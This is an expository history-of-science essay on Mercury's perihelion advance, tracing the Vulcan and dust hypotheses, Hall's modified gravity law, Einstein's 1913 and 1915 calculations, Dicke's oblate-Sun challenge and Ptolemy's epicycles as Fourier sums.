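Le Verrier dealt with the discrepancy in Mercury's motion by improving the analysis. Astronomers observe Mercury from the Earth, so an error in the Earth's calculated motion looks like an error in Mercury's. He first produced a better theory of the Earth's motion, then returned to Mercury with 397 positions measured in Paris and records of transits going back to 1697. Some transits still disagreed with the calculation by minutes, and he did not believe that observers as skilled as Lalande and Cassini had made mistakes of that size. When he added 38 arcseconds per century to the perihelion's motion and changed nothing else, the calculation matched every transit to within a second.

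Sources disagree about when Le Verrier first reported this. Wells (2016), in *When effective theories predict*, dates the announcement to 1845 and gives the 1859 figure as 35 arcseconds. An announcement in 1859 and a figure of 38 arcseconds are much better supported. Laskar quotes the letter in which Le Verrier announced the 38 arcseconds, printed in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences in September 1859. In 1845, by contrast, Le Verrier was reporting how well his theory of Mercury had done.

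In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb used transits from 1677 to 1881 and better calculations to raise the figure to 42.95, almost exactly the modern value of 42.98. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (Constantin, 2011) reports that Le Verrier could have come closer than the 38 he took from the transits, because his Paris observations give 42.8 when fitted by least squares. Since the two kinds of observation show nearly the same excess, a fault in either is an unlikely explanation.

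### Unseen matter near the Sun

The simplest remedy was to assume that Venus was heavier, since it causes more than half of the precession that the other planets produce in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier calculated that raising its mass by about a tenth would remove the discrepancy. But Venus also slowly changes the angle between the equator and the plane of the Earth's orbit, and a heavier Venus would change this angle faster than astronomers observed. He concluded that some unknown cause was acting on Mercury.

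A planet closer to the Sun than Mercury could be that cause. But such a planet should sometimes cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier wondered why nobody had noticed it. He therefore suggested that there might be many small bodies instead. In December 1859, Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier travelled to the doctor's village without warning, questioned him in detail and inspected his instruments. Two days later he presented the observation to the Academy. The supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

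Lescarbault's observation implied an orbit of just under 20 days, at about 0.14 of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Another French astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, said he had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same time, with a more powerful telescope, and had seen nothing. Other people reported transits, some based on old and undated observations. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed transits between 1761 and 1865. Le Verrier adjusted the orbit to fit new reports and predicted further transits, which did not happen. During a total eclipse in 1878, two experienced observers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported strange objects near the Sun, but their positions did not match, and a rival argued that they had seen known stars. Astronomers at the Lick Observatory in California photographed the area around the Sun during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and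 1908, then declared the search over.

Vulcan's mass was a problem even before the searches failed. Whitmore (2026) estimates in *The Mercury Puzzle* that a planet would need about half the Earth's mass to produce Mercury's advance if it orbited at 0.10 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, about a tenth of the Earth's mass at 0.25, and about five times Mercury's mass on Lescarbault's orbit. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) reports that a Vulcan with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not explain the advance on any realistic orbit. The best-fitting Vulcan has 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people could have seen it in antiquity. Even a genuine sighting of a small dark spot would therefore have explained little of Mercury's advance, because a planet that small is too light.

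Newcomb and others proposed that the mass was spread through a ring of dust or asteroids, which would explain why nobody had seen it. But a ring with enough gravity to move Mercury's perihelion would also have other effects. Steigman writes in *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* that it would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that conflicted with the observations.

Another proposal attributed the anomaly to the Sun's shape instead of unseen matter. A bulge at the Sun's equator would make its pull slightly different from that of a perfect sphere, causing the perihelion of a nearby planet to advance. Clemence put this contribution at 0.01 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty of 0.02, so even a generous estimate is more than a thousand times too small to explain the anomaly.

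The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed a version of the dust hypothesis that lasted longer. There is certainly some dust near the Sun, since it scatters sunlight and produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow visible after dusk and before dawn. Seeliger arranged the dust so that it would move Mercury's perihelion and disturb everything else as little as possible. Newcomb came to think this the best explanation. It was less arbitrary than inventing a planet, since people could see the glow. But the dust's mass could not be measured directly from the glow, and Seeliger had considerable freedom to choose how much dust there was and where it lay. His explanation therefore gained little support from matching the motion of Mercury's perihelion, the one number he had designed it to fit.

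### Changing the inverse-square law

Newton proved that orbits would turn if gravity did not weaken exactly with the square of distance. *Framework Confirmation by Newtonian Abduction* (2018) describes how he used the near absence of motion in perihelia as evidence for the inverse-square law. By the same reasoning, an unexplained advance of a perihelion might show that the law was slightly wrong.

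An earlier attempt to use this argument had failed. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut could not calculate the correct motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the Earth. *The first-order orbital equation* (2025) quotes his proposal to add a second term to the law of gravity, which would weaken with the fourth power of distance and so matter only at short distances. He later found that a better calculation removed the discrepancy without the extra term.

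Newcomb considered the same kind of term for Mercury in 1882 and called it "out of the question" because it grows so quickly at short distances. According to Wells's formula, a term that applies to all matter and is large enough to give Mercury its 43 arcseconds would exceed the ordinary force between any two bodies less than about 16,000 kilometres apart, including the Earth and anything falling towards its surface.

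Asaph Hall, another American astronomer, suggested a much gentler change in 1894. He kept a single term and altered the exponent, so that gravity weakens as 1/r²⁺ᵈ, where r is the distance and d is a tiny number. For an orbit that is close to a circle, the angle from one perihelion to the next is then 2π/√(1 − d) radians. When d is zero this is 2π, a full turn, and the perihelion stays put. When d is very small it is about 2π + πd, so the perihelion advances by πd on every orbit. The value that Mercury requires follows in three steps:

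- Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so 43 arcseconds per century is 0.104 arcseconds per orbit.
- There are 206,265 arcseconds in a radian, so this is 0.0000005 radians.
- Dividing by π gives d = 0.00000016.

Hall's exponent was therefore 2.00000016. A difference this small from 2 would be almost impossible to notice in a laboratory. It changes the ratio of gravity's strength at one metre to its strength at the Earth's distance from the Sun by about four parts in a million.

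Unlike Seeliger's dust, Hall's law left nothing to adjust once d had been chosen to fit Mercury. Every orbit, whatever its size, had to advance by the same 0.104 arcseconds per revolution. The figures available at the time do not support Berche and Medina's claim that this spoiled the results for the other planets. The perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is hard to locate, so astronomers multiplied the advance by the orbit's eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and 0.206 for Mercury. The last column of the table gives the observed values that Einstein quoted in 1915, as reported in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021).

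| Planet | Extra advance under Hall's law (arcseconds per century) | The same, times eccentricity | Observed, times eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 8.8 | 8.48 ± 0.43 |
| Venus | 16.8 | 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.25 |
| Earth | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 ± 0.13 |
| Mars | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 ± 0.35 |

Hall's law agrees with all four, so astronomers in the 1890s had no strong reason to reject it based on the planets' motions. Newcomb himself proposed a change to the inverse-square law in 1895. Better measurements later counted against Hall's law. Wells lists an unexplained advance of 5.0 ± 1.2 arcseconds per century for the Earth, less than half of what the law requires.

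The Moon provided a much better test because it orbits so often, about 1,337 times a century. Hall's law would add 0.104 arcseconds to the motion of its perigee with each orbit, or about 140 arcseconds per century. Detecting this took a very accurate calculation, since the Sun's pull already moves the perigee about 14.6 million arcseconds per century, carrying it around the Earth in less than nine years. The mathematician Ernest Brown made such a calculation in the early 1900s, and Newton's law accounted for the perigee's motion too closely to allow another 140 arcseconds. Steigman likewise gives the conflict with the Moon's orbit as the reason Hall's law failed.

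### Should astronomers have doubted Newton sooner?

For most of this period astronomers had good reasons to keep Newton's law. It had survived Clairaut's doubts about the Moon, and the discovery of Neptune had explained the unexpected motion of Uranus. Astronomers who suspected an overlooked body or a faulty calculation in 1859 were therefore relying on the kind of explanation that had worked before. Several such explanations were also still untested. Astronomers could not rule out a planet hidden in the Sun's glare until they had searched for it during eclipses, which took decades.

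Astronomers did not doubt that the discrepancy was real, even though it was small. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, so 43 is roughly one part in 12 million. But the estimate Einstein used, 45 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 5, was nine times its uncertainty. Because the discrepancy was so small, a modest amount of unseen matter could cause it, and any replacement for Newton's law had to give almost exactly the same answers everywhere else. No proposed replacement met this requirement until Einstein's general theory of relativity, which gave the 43 arcseconds in 1915.

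Wells argues that physicists should have expected an effect like Mercury's before anyone measured it. The basic symmetries of Newtonian physics, that its laws are the same in every place, in every direction and at every time, allow small extra terms in the law of gravity just as readily as an exact inverse-square law. Such terms make orbits slowly rotate. Physicists also had older reasons to doubt Newton's law, which treats gravity as acting instantly across empty space. Newton found action without contact inconceivable. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought instant action was implausible but kept the law because it was simple and fitted the observations so well. Mercury is the fastest planet, so it was the natural place to check whether the law failed for fast-moving bodies.

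Wells also estimates the size of the effect. The strength of gravity, the Sun's mass and the speed of light, which astronomers knew to within a few percent by 1729, combine to give a length of about 1.5 kilometres. If the correction to the Sun's gravity depends on this length in the simplest way, Mercury's perihelion advances by about 14 arcseconds per century. The true advance requires a length of 4.4 kilometres. Getting within a factor of three is impressive, but Wells knew the answer when he chose the form of the correction, and an astronomer in 1800 would have had many other forms to choose from.

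In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a law in which gravity travels at the speed of light. It correctly gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds without any adjustable constant. Critics objected that the formula did not follow from his assumptions, and Einstein later called the paper "utterly worthless". Wells thinks this was too harsh, and he has a point, since a simple formula that works deserves to have its other consequences checked. But Gerber had matched a number that astronomers already knew, and without a sound derivation they had little reason to trust the formula anywhere else.

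Wells's argument supports testing small changes to the law early more than it supports giving the law up. Hall's proposal shows how useful such a test could be, because one line of arithmetic was enough to work out how the Moon should move if the proposal were right. Astronomers could have tried the same thing in the 1860s, while they were still looking for Vulcan. Wells's argument also counts against the certainty that some astronomers retained. In a work published in 1910, Newcomb wrote that the evidence "seems to preclude the possibility of any deviation from that law". By then astronomers had ruled out Vulcan, the ring and a flattened Sun as explanations, which left a cloud of dust whose mass nobody had measured. It still made sense to calculate with Newton's law, since no other law did better, but there was no longer much reason to be sure that it was exact.

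## Mercury's orbit after Einstein

Albert Einstein had hoped since at least 1907 that a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's extra advance. He first tested this in June 1913, when his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, visited him in Zurich. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had recently written up a preliminary version of general relativity, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") theory after a word in its title. Einstein and Besso calculated how Mercury should move under this theory and found that it accounted for less than half of the discrepancy, but Einstein kept the theory for another two years.

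### The calculation of 1913

About 50 pages of the two men's working notes survive. The notes stayed with Besso's family, and historians learned of them only in the late 1980s.

If no other bodies act on a planet and the Sun, Newton's law gives an angle of exactly 180 degrees between the perihelion and the aphelion, the farthest point of the orbit. Any excess over 180 degrees is the perihelion advance for half an orbit. Einstein calculated the Sun's gravitational field by successive approximation, starting with empty space and adding smaller and smaller corrections. Besso derived an equation for the planet's path through this field. Einstein then solved the equation, but his approximation was so crude that he got Newton's result of exactly 180 degrees. Besso repeated the last steps more carefully and found a small excess.

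When Einstein put Mercury's numbers into his formula, he got 1,821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined. He wrote "independently checked" next to this figure. The mistake was in the Sun's mass, which he had calculated from the Earth's volume and density and the ratio of the two bodies' masses. His figure for the volume was ten times too large. The formula contained the square of the Sun's mass, so his result was a hundred times too large. Besso pencilled the correction on one page, with an exclamation mark, so he probably noticed the mistake first. With the right mass, the theory gives 18 arcseconds.

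Einstein wanted to explain a gap of 45 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 5. He and Besso looked for other effects in the theory that might supply the rest, including the effect of the Sun's rotation. They overestimated this effect at least a hundredfold, but even their figure was much too small, and the effect turned the orbit the wrong way.

Einstein did not publish the result. In early 1914 he sent the notes to Besso and urged him to finish the project, but Besso never completed his planned paper. That December the Dutch physicist Johannes Droste reported that the astronomer Willem de Sitter had also got 18 arcseconds from the *Entwurf* theory.

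### Why Einstein kept the draft theory

In *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, the historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn call Einstein's decision to continue with his theory "perfectly rational", although on a strict reading of Popper he should have accepted that it was false and started again. They think a genuine prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have decisively refuted the theory, whereas a prediction of 18 was disappointing but not very troubling.

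Duhem's argument shows that logic alone does not separate the two cases. Janssen and Renn say little about why they differ, but Einstein and Besso's search for other effects suggests the reason. If a theory predicts too little, another cause may supply the rest. In 1913 many astronomers still believed in Seeliger's dust, and if dust could provide 43 arcseconds for Newton's theory, it could provide 27 for Einstein's. To cancel an excess of nearly 1,800 arcseconds, something would have to turn Mercury's orbit backwards more than three times as strongly as all the other planets together turn it forwards, and astronomers could hardly have overlooked that. The familiar candidates, an inner planet or a flattened Sun, also move the perihelion forwards, so they could make up a shortfall but would increase an excess.

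The *Entwurf* theory's prediction for the precession of Mercury's perihelion was off by 27 arcseconds per century, but Newton's was off by 45. Einstein therefore also had no reason to return to Newton's theory because of Mercury.

Janssen and Renn notice that their argument has an awkward consequence, which is that if a theory can miss more than half of the effect without much harm, getting all of it right seems less important. Einstein might have agreed. In 1952 he wrote to the physicist Max Born that his equations would be convincing even if nobody had observed the motion of Mercury's perihelion or the other classic effects. But partial success is easy to achieve, because if a theory predicts only some of the advance, dust can be used to explain the rest. A theory that predicts the full advance leaves no remainder to explain this way, and it would be in trouble if the dust turned out to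 be heavy.

Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, attributes Einstein's patience to another calculation in the same notes. Einstein wanted his theory to treat rotation as relative, an idea he took from the physicist Ernst Mach. People on a merry-go-round feel a push outwards, and Einstein hoped to describe this push as a gravitational field. If he was right, the field seen from a rotating platform had to satisfy his equations. He checked this with the approximation method he had used for the Sun's field. Done correctly, the calculation gives only three quarters of the term he needed, but Einstein made several mistakes, including a wrong sign, got the full term and marked it as correct. Weinstein argues that Einstein saw the two problems as connected, and that as long as he believed his equations could handle rotation, he hoped further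 terms would eventually correct the 18 arcseconds.

The best evidence for this connection is a letter Einstein wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich on 30 September 1915. He said he had found a blatant contradiction in his theory, because the equations failed for rotation after all, and that the Mercury calculation no doubt suffered from the same fault. He had therefore linked the two problems by then, but what he thought in 1913 remains a guess. Weinstein's account is also compatible with Janssen and Renn's. Einstein may have been confident because of a mistake about rotation and still have had good reason not to give up over Mercury.

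The failure over rotation was a major reason Einstein abandoned the *Entwurf* theory. Besso had recorded a warning about it in August 1913, but Einstein accepted the point only when he redid the calculation himself. In the autumn of 1915 he also found a gap in his proof that the *Entwurf* equations were the only ones that met his requirements. On 28 November he listed his reasons for dropping the theory in a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, including the 18-arcsecond result. He had known about that result for over two years, but he counted it against the theory only after he had found other faults and had a better theory.

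### Forty-three arcseconds

Einstein presented the new theory to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in four papers in November 1915. Unlike the *Entwurf* equations, its equations keep the same form in every coordinate system. In the third paper, on 18 November, he reported that they accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds in Mercury's motion. David Hilbert, a mathematician working on the same problem, marvelled at how fast Einstein could calculate, because Einstein had not told Hilbert that he had already practised with Besso.

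The new theory changes the equation of the orbit by a single term. Let r be the planet's distance from the Sun, x = 1/r, and φ the angle through which the planet has moved. In Newton's theory the path satisfies

(dx/dφ)² = C + Dx − x²

where C and D are constants for the particular orbit. Einstein's theory adds αx³ on the right. Here α = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and c the speed of light, which comes to about 3 kilometres. At Mercury's distance the new term is only about a twenty-millionth of the x² term. But it makes the angle between perihelion and aphelion slightly larger than π radians, which is 180 degrees. Doubling the excess gives the advance for a whole orbit:

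advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

The semi-major axis a is half the length of the ellipse, and e is its eccentricity. For Mercury:

- GM/c² for the Sun is 1.477 kilometres, and 6π times this is 27.83 kilometres.
- With a = 57.91 million kilometres and e = 0.2056, a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres.
- Dividing the first length by the second gives 0.000000502 radians per orbit, or 0.1035 arcseconds.
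- Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century, which makes 43.0 arcseconds.

The *Entwurf* formula was the same but gave 5/12 of this amount. In that theory the Sun's field affected the measure of time but left space flat. In the new theory space near the Sun is curved too, and Einstein told Besso in January 1916 that this was why the effect was so much larger. Kepler's third law links the Sun's mass to the planet's period and distance, so one factor of the mass cancels and the mass appears only once in the new formula. In 1913 Einstein had entered the mass, the period and the distance separately, so his error counted twice.

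Einstein could not adjust anything in the formula to fit Mercury. The Earth's distance from the Sun and the length of the year determine GM, physicists had measured the speed of light, c, in experiments, and astronomers knew the size and shape of Mercury's orbit from its observed positions. Hall, by contrast, had chosen his exponent to produce the right advance, and Seeliger had arranged his dust to do the same. Weinstein reports that Einstein told Hilbert his result followed without any guiding hypotheses. Einstein changed the equations once more, on 25 November, but only for places that contain matter, so the calculation for the empty space around the Sun stayed the same.

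The calculation still relied on auxiliary hypotheses. Einstein treated the Sun as a perfect sphere and ignored any unseen matter near it. He had also found one solution for the Sun's field and assumed that any other would describe the same physical situation, in a passage the physicist Paul Ehrenfest teasingly called "your incantation". Karl Schwarzschild sent Einstein an exact solution in December 1915, and in 1923 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that it was the only one for a spherical body surrounded by empty space.

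Einstein's paper also reported results that fitted less well. Astronomers had found unexplained advances of 11 arcseconds for the Earth and 9 for Mars, while his formula gave 4 and 1. He gave these figures little weight because both orbits are nearly circular. When the advances are multiplied by eccentricity, as in the earlier comparison with Hall's law, his predictions for Mercury, Venus and the Earth all lie within the observational uncertainty, but for Mars the formula gives 0.13, against an observed 0.75 ± 0.35. Hall's law gave a somewhat better 0.5 for Mars, so the planets alone did not favour Einstein over Hall in 1915. The Moon's orbit around the Earth did favour Einstein, because his formula gives it an advance of less than a tenth of an arcsecond per century, where Hall's law had required an impossible 140.

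### How the anomaly became evidence against Newton

In 1882, Newcomb calculated a figure of 43 arcseconds, which Newtonian astronomers set aside as something they would explain eventually. In 1915, without any significant new observation of Mercury, the figure became evidence against Newton's law because Einstein's theory implied this particular number.

Newton's law, together with an unknown amount of dust, had been compatible with almost any small advance. If Newcomb had found 30 or 60 arcseconds, astronomers could have changed the proposed amount of dust to fit. After November 1915, anyone who preferred dust had to suppose that it happened to produce the same advance that Einstein had calculated from the Sun's mass and the speed of light. This was possible but would have been a remarkable coincidence. Einstein also cited a criticism of the dust explanation that Freundlich had published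 that year.

Changing the theory had also become less disruptive, which weakened Duhem's reason for preferring small corrections. Einstein's equations give Newton's as a first approximation, so astronomers could accept them without giving up the Newtonian prediction of Neptune or their tables of the planets. They still used Newtonian methods to calculate the 530 or so arcseconds of precession that come from the other planets, and needed Einstein's theory only for the remainder.

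Some physicists tried to derive the remainder without general relativity. Emil Wiechert published an attempt in 1916, and the following year Ernst Gehrcke arranged for a journal to reprint Gerber's old paper. Einstein dismissed both.

The November paper also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds, twice Einstein's earlier figure, and measurements from British eclipse expeditions in 1919 supported the new value. Nobody had known this result in advance, whereas Einstein had known for years what a theory of gravity had to give for Mercury's orbit. Philosophers disagree about how much a fact that was already known can support a theory.

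To explain Mercury's orbit, Newtonians had needed auxiliary hypotheses in which unseen matter or the shape of the Sun had a large effect. Einstein's explanation worked only if these effects were close to zero. In 1915 the measurements had an uncertainty of 5 arcseconds, too large to reveal a small extra effect, but they were much more precise half a century later.

### A flattened Sun

By the 1960s the observed excess was 43.1 arcseconds, within 1% of Einstein's prediction. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed a rival theory, which added to Einstein's a second field determined by all the matter in the universe. It predicted an advance roughly 10% smaller than Einstein's, so it could match Mercury's orbit only if something else supplied about 4 arcseconds. Dicke thought the shape of the Sun might supply them. He suspected that the solar wind had slowed the Sun's outer layer but that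 its core still rotated once every day or two, which would make the Sun bulge at its equator.

Dicke and Mark Goldenberg measured the Sun's shape at Princeton in the summer of 1966. Physics Today's *Oblate Sun Supports Scalar-Tensor Theory* describes how they projected the Sun's image onto a disc that blocked all but a thin ring of light at the edge. Behind the disc, a notched wheel turned 123 times a second and let the light through to a detector. If the Sun was flattened, the light would flicker at twice the wheel's rate, because the wheel would pass the bulge twice in each turn. They rotated the apparatus, including the mirrors, by 90 degrees at intervals to cancel instrumental errors.

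A round Sun with a brighter equator could produce the same flicker. To test for this, Dicke and Goldenberg varied the width of the exposed ring. A bulge would add the same amount of light at any width, while a brighter equatorial region would add more as the ring widened. The extra light stayed about the same, so they concluded that the Sun's radius was larger at the equator than at the poles by 5.0 ± 0.7 parts in 100,000, or about 35 kilometres.

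To find the effect on Mercury, they had to get from the visible shape to the distribution of mass. The known rotation of the surface should flatten the Sun by about one part in 100,000 even if its mass were arranged almost spherically. The rest of the flattening implied that the mass itself bulged, and astronomers measure this with a number called the quadrupole moment, J₂. For a planet that orbits close to the plane of the Sun's equator, with R as the Sun's radius, it adds

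advance per orbit = 3πJ₂ (R / (a(1 − e²)))²

*Solar Oblateness from Archimedes to Dicke* lists a slightly smaller flattening from Dicke, 4.51 parts in 100,000, with a J₂ of 0.0000247. With this J₂, the formula gives 3.1 arcseconds per century. Dicke and Goldenberg's 1967 figure was 8% of the relativistic advance, or about 3.4 arcseconds per century.

The table shows what each theory then predicted, in arcseconds per century, after subtracting the pulls of the other planets. The observed value was 43.1.

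| Theory | With an almost round Sun | With Dicke and Goldenberg's Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0 | 3.4 |
| Einstein | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| Brans and Dicke | 38.7 | 42.1 |

The bulge barely helped Newton's theory, but with it included, Einstein's predicted too large a shift in Mercury's orbit. General relativity's exact agreement with the orbit would have been an accident, caused by leaving out the Sun's shape. Dicke told a meeting in New York in January 1967 that it would not surprise him if general relativity was "just plain wrong". According to Physics Today, the audience raised many objections, and he seemed to have thought of all of them.

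The Brans–Dicke theory could absorb the discrepancy because it had an adjustable parameter, according to the physics reference page *mercury orbit*. That flexibility also made its agreement with the orbit less impressive. But Dicke was right that Mercury's orbit could not decide between this theory and general relativity until someone knew the Sun's shape, because the two theories matched the orbit for different shapes of the Sun.

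Other scientists looked for a fault in the measurement. In *Photospheric Faculae and the Solar Oblateness*, Chapman and Ingersoll (1972) proposed that the extra light came from faculae, bright patches on the Sun's surface, near the edge of the disc at the equator. The test with the exposed ring could miss such patches. If the extra brightness lies in a narrow band at the very edge, a wider ring takes in no more of it, and the band looks just like a bulge. In *Faculae and the Solar Oblateness*, a summary of their argument, they acknowledged that a gravitational bulge of this size would require physicists to re-examine Einstein's whole theory, but they doubted that the extra light was evidence of the Sun's shape.

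Henry Hill's group measured the Sun's shape again with a telescope built for the purpose near Tucson, Arizona. In 1973 they found a difference between the equatorial and polar radii of 9.2 ± 6.3 thousandths of an arcsecond, as seen from the Earth. This was about a fifth of Dicke and Goldenberg's value and close to what the rotation of the surface alone would produce. Critics also pointed out that a large bulge would disturb the orbits of other planets.

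Relativists reacted to Dicke's result much as Newtonians had reacted to Le Verrier's anomaly, by keeping the theory and suspecting something else. They had a better case, because they could name a specific source of error and another telescope could check the result within a few years.

Studies of the Sun's vibrations later provided evidence about its interior, because the frequencies of sound waves inside the Sun depend on how its layers rotate. Will (2001), in *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment*, uses solar models that agree with these vibrations and finds that the Sun's flattening affects Mercury's orbit by less than the error in measuring that orbit. Radar observations between 1966 and 1990 measured the excess advance to within about 0.1%, or 0.04 arcseconds per century.

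By current estimates, the Sun's flattening advances Mercury's perihelion by about 0.03 arcseconds per century, roughly a hundredth of what Dicke and Goldenberg's measurement implied. General relativity contributes 42.98 arcseconds per century. The Sun's rotation reduces the advance by 0.002 arcseconds per century, so Einstein and Besso were right in 1913 that an effect of this kind would be tiny and would oppose the advance.

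Researchers can also infer J₂ from Mercury's orbit, but if they assume that general relativity is exact and attribute whatever is left over to the Sun's shape, they cannot then use the result to test general relativity. *Does the Sun have a Dark Disk?* (2024) therefore quotes estimates made with and without this assumption. It also reports that the uncertainty in J₂ becomes about four times larger when researchers account for how all the other bodies in the solar system affect the orbits of Mercury and the Earth.

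The paper uses these estimates to look for unseen matter near the Sun. Matter that gives off no light could affect Mercury's orbit without changing the Sun's visible shape or its vibrations, so a mismatch between the methods might reveal it. The search relies on Einstein's theory or a close variant of it, whereas Le Verrier's search for such matter relied on Newton's law. Better data may come from BepiColombo, a European and Japanese spacecraft that should enter orbit around Mercury in November 2026.

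## Ptolemy's epicycles and theories that can fit almost anything

When a theory is as adjustable as Seeliger's dust hypothesis, critics often accuse its defenders of "adding epicycles". The phrase refers to the astronomical system that Claudius Ptolemy set out in the *Almagest* around AD 150. An *epicycle* is a small circle on which a planet moves while the circle's centre moves round a larger one. An astronomer can reproduce almost any path with enough epicycles, but Ptolemy used only a few, and his models could fail to match observations.

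### How the model works

A planet usually drifts eastwards against the stars. From time to time it slows, stops, moves westwards for weeks or months, and then turns east again. Mars does this about every 780 days.

Greek astronomers called such an irregularity an anomaly. They meant a departure from steady motion that a theory was supposed to reproduce, not a conflict with the theory. Hanson's *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* quotes a passage in which Ptolemy has the planet move on its epicycle at the speed "of the anomaly". Astronomers still use "anomalistic month" for the time the Moon takes to return to the point of its orbit closest to Earth.

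In Ptolemy's model of Mars, a point travels eastwards round a large circle, the *deferent*, in 687 days. Mars moves round an epicycle centred on this point, also eastwards. When Mars is on the outer side of the epicycle, both motions carry it east. When it is on the inner side, nearest the Earth, the epicycle carries it west, and Mars appears to go backwards if this motion is the faster of the two. With the Earth at the centre for simplicity, the calculation is:

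- Let the deferent have a radius of 1 and the epicycle a radius of 0.656. The centre of the epicycle moves 0.524 degrees a day, and the line from there to Mars turns 0.986 degrees a day, the same rate as the Sun.
- Multiplying each radius by its rate gives an eastward speed of 0.524 and a westward speed of 0.647, so Mars moves west at 0.123.
- Mars is then only 0.344 from the Earth, so it appears to move west by 0.123/0.344, or about 0.36 degrees a day.

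On the far side of the epicycle the speeds add up, and Mars appears to move east by about 0.71 degrees a day.

If the Earth were at the centre, every backward loop would be the same size. Hipparchus, the leading Greek astronomer of the second century BC, knew that they were not. In a passage quoted in *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, Ptolemy says that Hipparchus offered no planetary theory of his own, but arranged the observations to show that they disagreed with the existing theories.

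Ptolemy dealt with the unequal loops by placing the Earth away from the deferent's centre. He also chose a point, which later astronomers called the *equant*, at the same distance on the other side of the centre. Someone standing at the equant would see the epicycle's centre move at a constant rate, so it actually moves fastest when it is nearest the Earth. This closely approximates how a planet on an elliptical orbit speeds up as it nears the Sun.

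### Did astronomers keep adding epicycles?

In a common version of the history, medieval astronomers patched Ptolemy's system by adding epicycles to epicycles until it became too complicated to keep. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* put the number at 40 to 60 per planet by the thirteenth century. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote in 1962 that the system's complexity had grown far faster than its accuracy, and that its condition before Copernicus was a scandal.

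In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, the historian Owen Gingerich (1975) checked the story against the tables that astronomers used. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which date from the thirteenth century and were still the standard around 1500. For the outer planets, he found Ptolemy's own model, with one epicycle per planet and almost all of Ptolemy's numbers. He then used the tables to generate daily positions for three centuries and compared them with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of his day. The positions agreed so closely that Stoeffler must have used the same model. Astronomers before 1450 also left almost no recorded observations, so they had little reason to add circles.

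Popular accounts often contrast 80 circles for Ptolemy with 34 for Copernicus. The figure of 34 is Copernicus's own, from an early sketch of his theory. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, an online essay, quotes his count: seven circles for Mercury, five for Venus, three for the Earth, four for the Moon, and five each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The essay also repeats the claim that Ptolemy needed epicycles upon epicycles. When Gingerich counted only the circles that determine a planet's position along the zodiac, he got 15 for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus.

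Copernicus's system was not clearly more accurate either. Gingerich compared Stoeffler's positions for Mars with modern calculations and found that they were sometimes wrong by 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full Moon. Tables based on Copernicus were wrong by nearly as much in 1625. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the period, had found an error of more than 5 degrees in them in August 1593, and in some of his comparisons the older tables did better. Copernicus knew that the old tables were inaccurate, and noted in his own copy that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its predicted position, but he did not fix the problem.

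Copernicus needed epicycles because he insisted that heavenly motions were combinations of steady circular ones. Planets follow ellipses at varying speeds, so a single circle round the Sun gives the wrong positions. He regarded the equant as a violation of steady motion and replaced it with small extra circles. He even placed one epicycle on another in his theory of the Moon, as Gallavotti (2008) shows in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*. Stacking epicycles, which people now attribute to Ptolemy's followers, is therefore easier to find in Copernicus.

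Copernicus's system gave the planets' orbits a fixed scale, set by the Earth's orbit. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer could double the size of a planet's deferent and epicycle together without changing the planet's direction in the sky, so the planets' relative distances were a matter of choice. Copernicus compared the older arrangement to a body assembled from unrelated limbs, a "monster rather than man". Gingerich concludes that Copernicus was moved by the beauty of the new scheme and not by a crisis, which on his reading would have existed since Ptolemy's time. The evidence about the tables is very strong. Gingerich's view of Copernicus's motives is less certain, because it rests largely on a preface that Copernicus wrote to defend the book, and Gingerich grants that someone who already believes in the crisis could read it the other way.

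### Why enough circles can fit almost any path

Each circle in such a model acts like an arrow of fixed length that turns at a fixed rate from some starting direction. Laying the arrows end to end adds them, and their sum gives the planet's position. Mathematicians call such a sum a Fourier series, after Joseph Fourier, who used these sums in the early nineteenth century to build complicated repeating patterns from simple ones. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) includes epicycles among its applications for this reason.

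Hanson published a proof in 1960 that covers any closed path that has no breaks and a finite length. However small an error someone is willing to accept, a finite number of circles will keep the planet within that error for all time. The path can even be a square. For a planet that moves round a square at constant speed, the position at time t is

e^(it) + (1/9)e^(−3it) + (1/25)e^(5it) + (1/49)e^(−7it) + …

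Each term is one circle. The second has 1/9 the radius of the first and turns three times as fast in the opposite direction. The third has 1/25 the radius of the first and turns five times as fast in the same direction as the first. Two circles keep the planet within 7% of a side's length of where it should be, and ten keep it within 1.5%.

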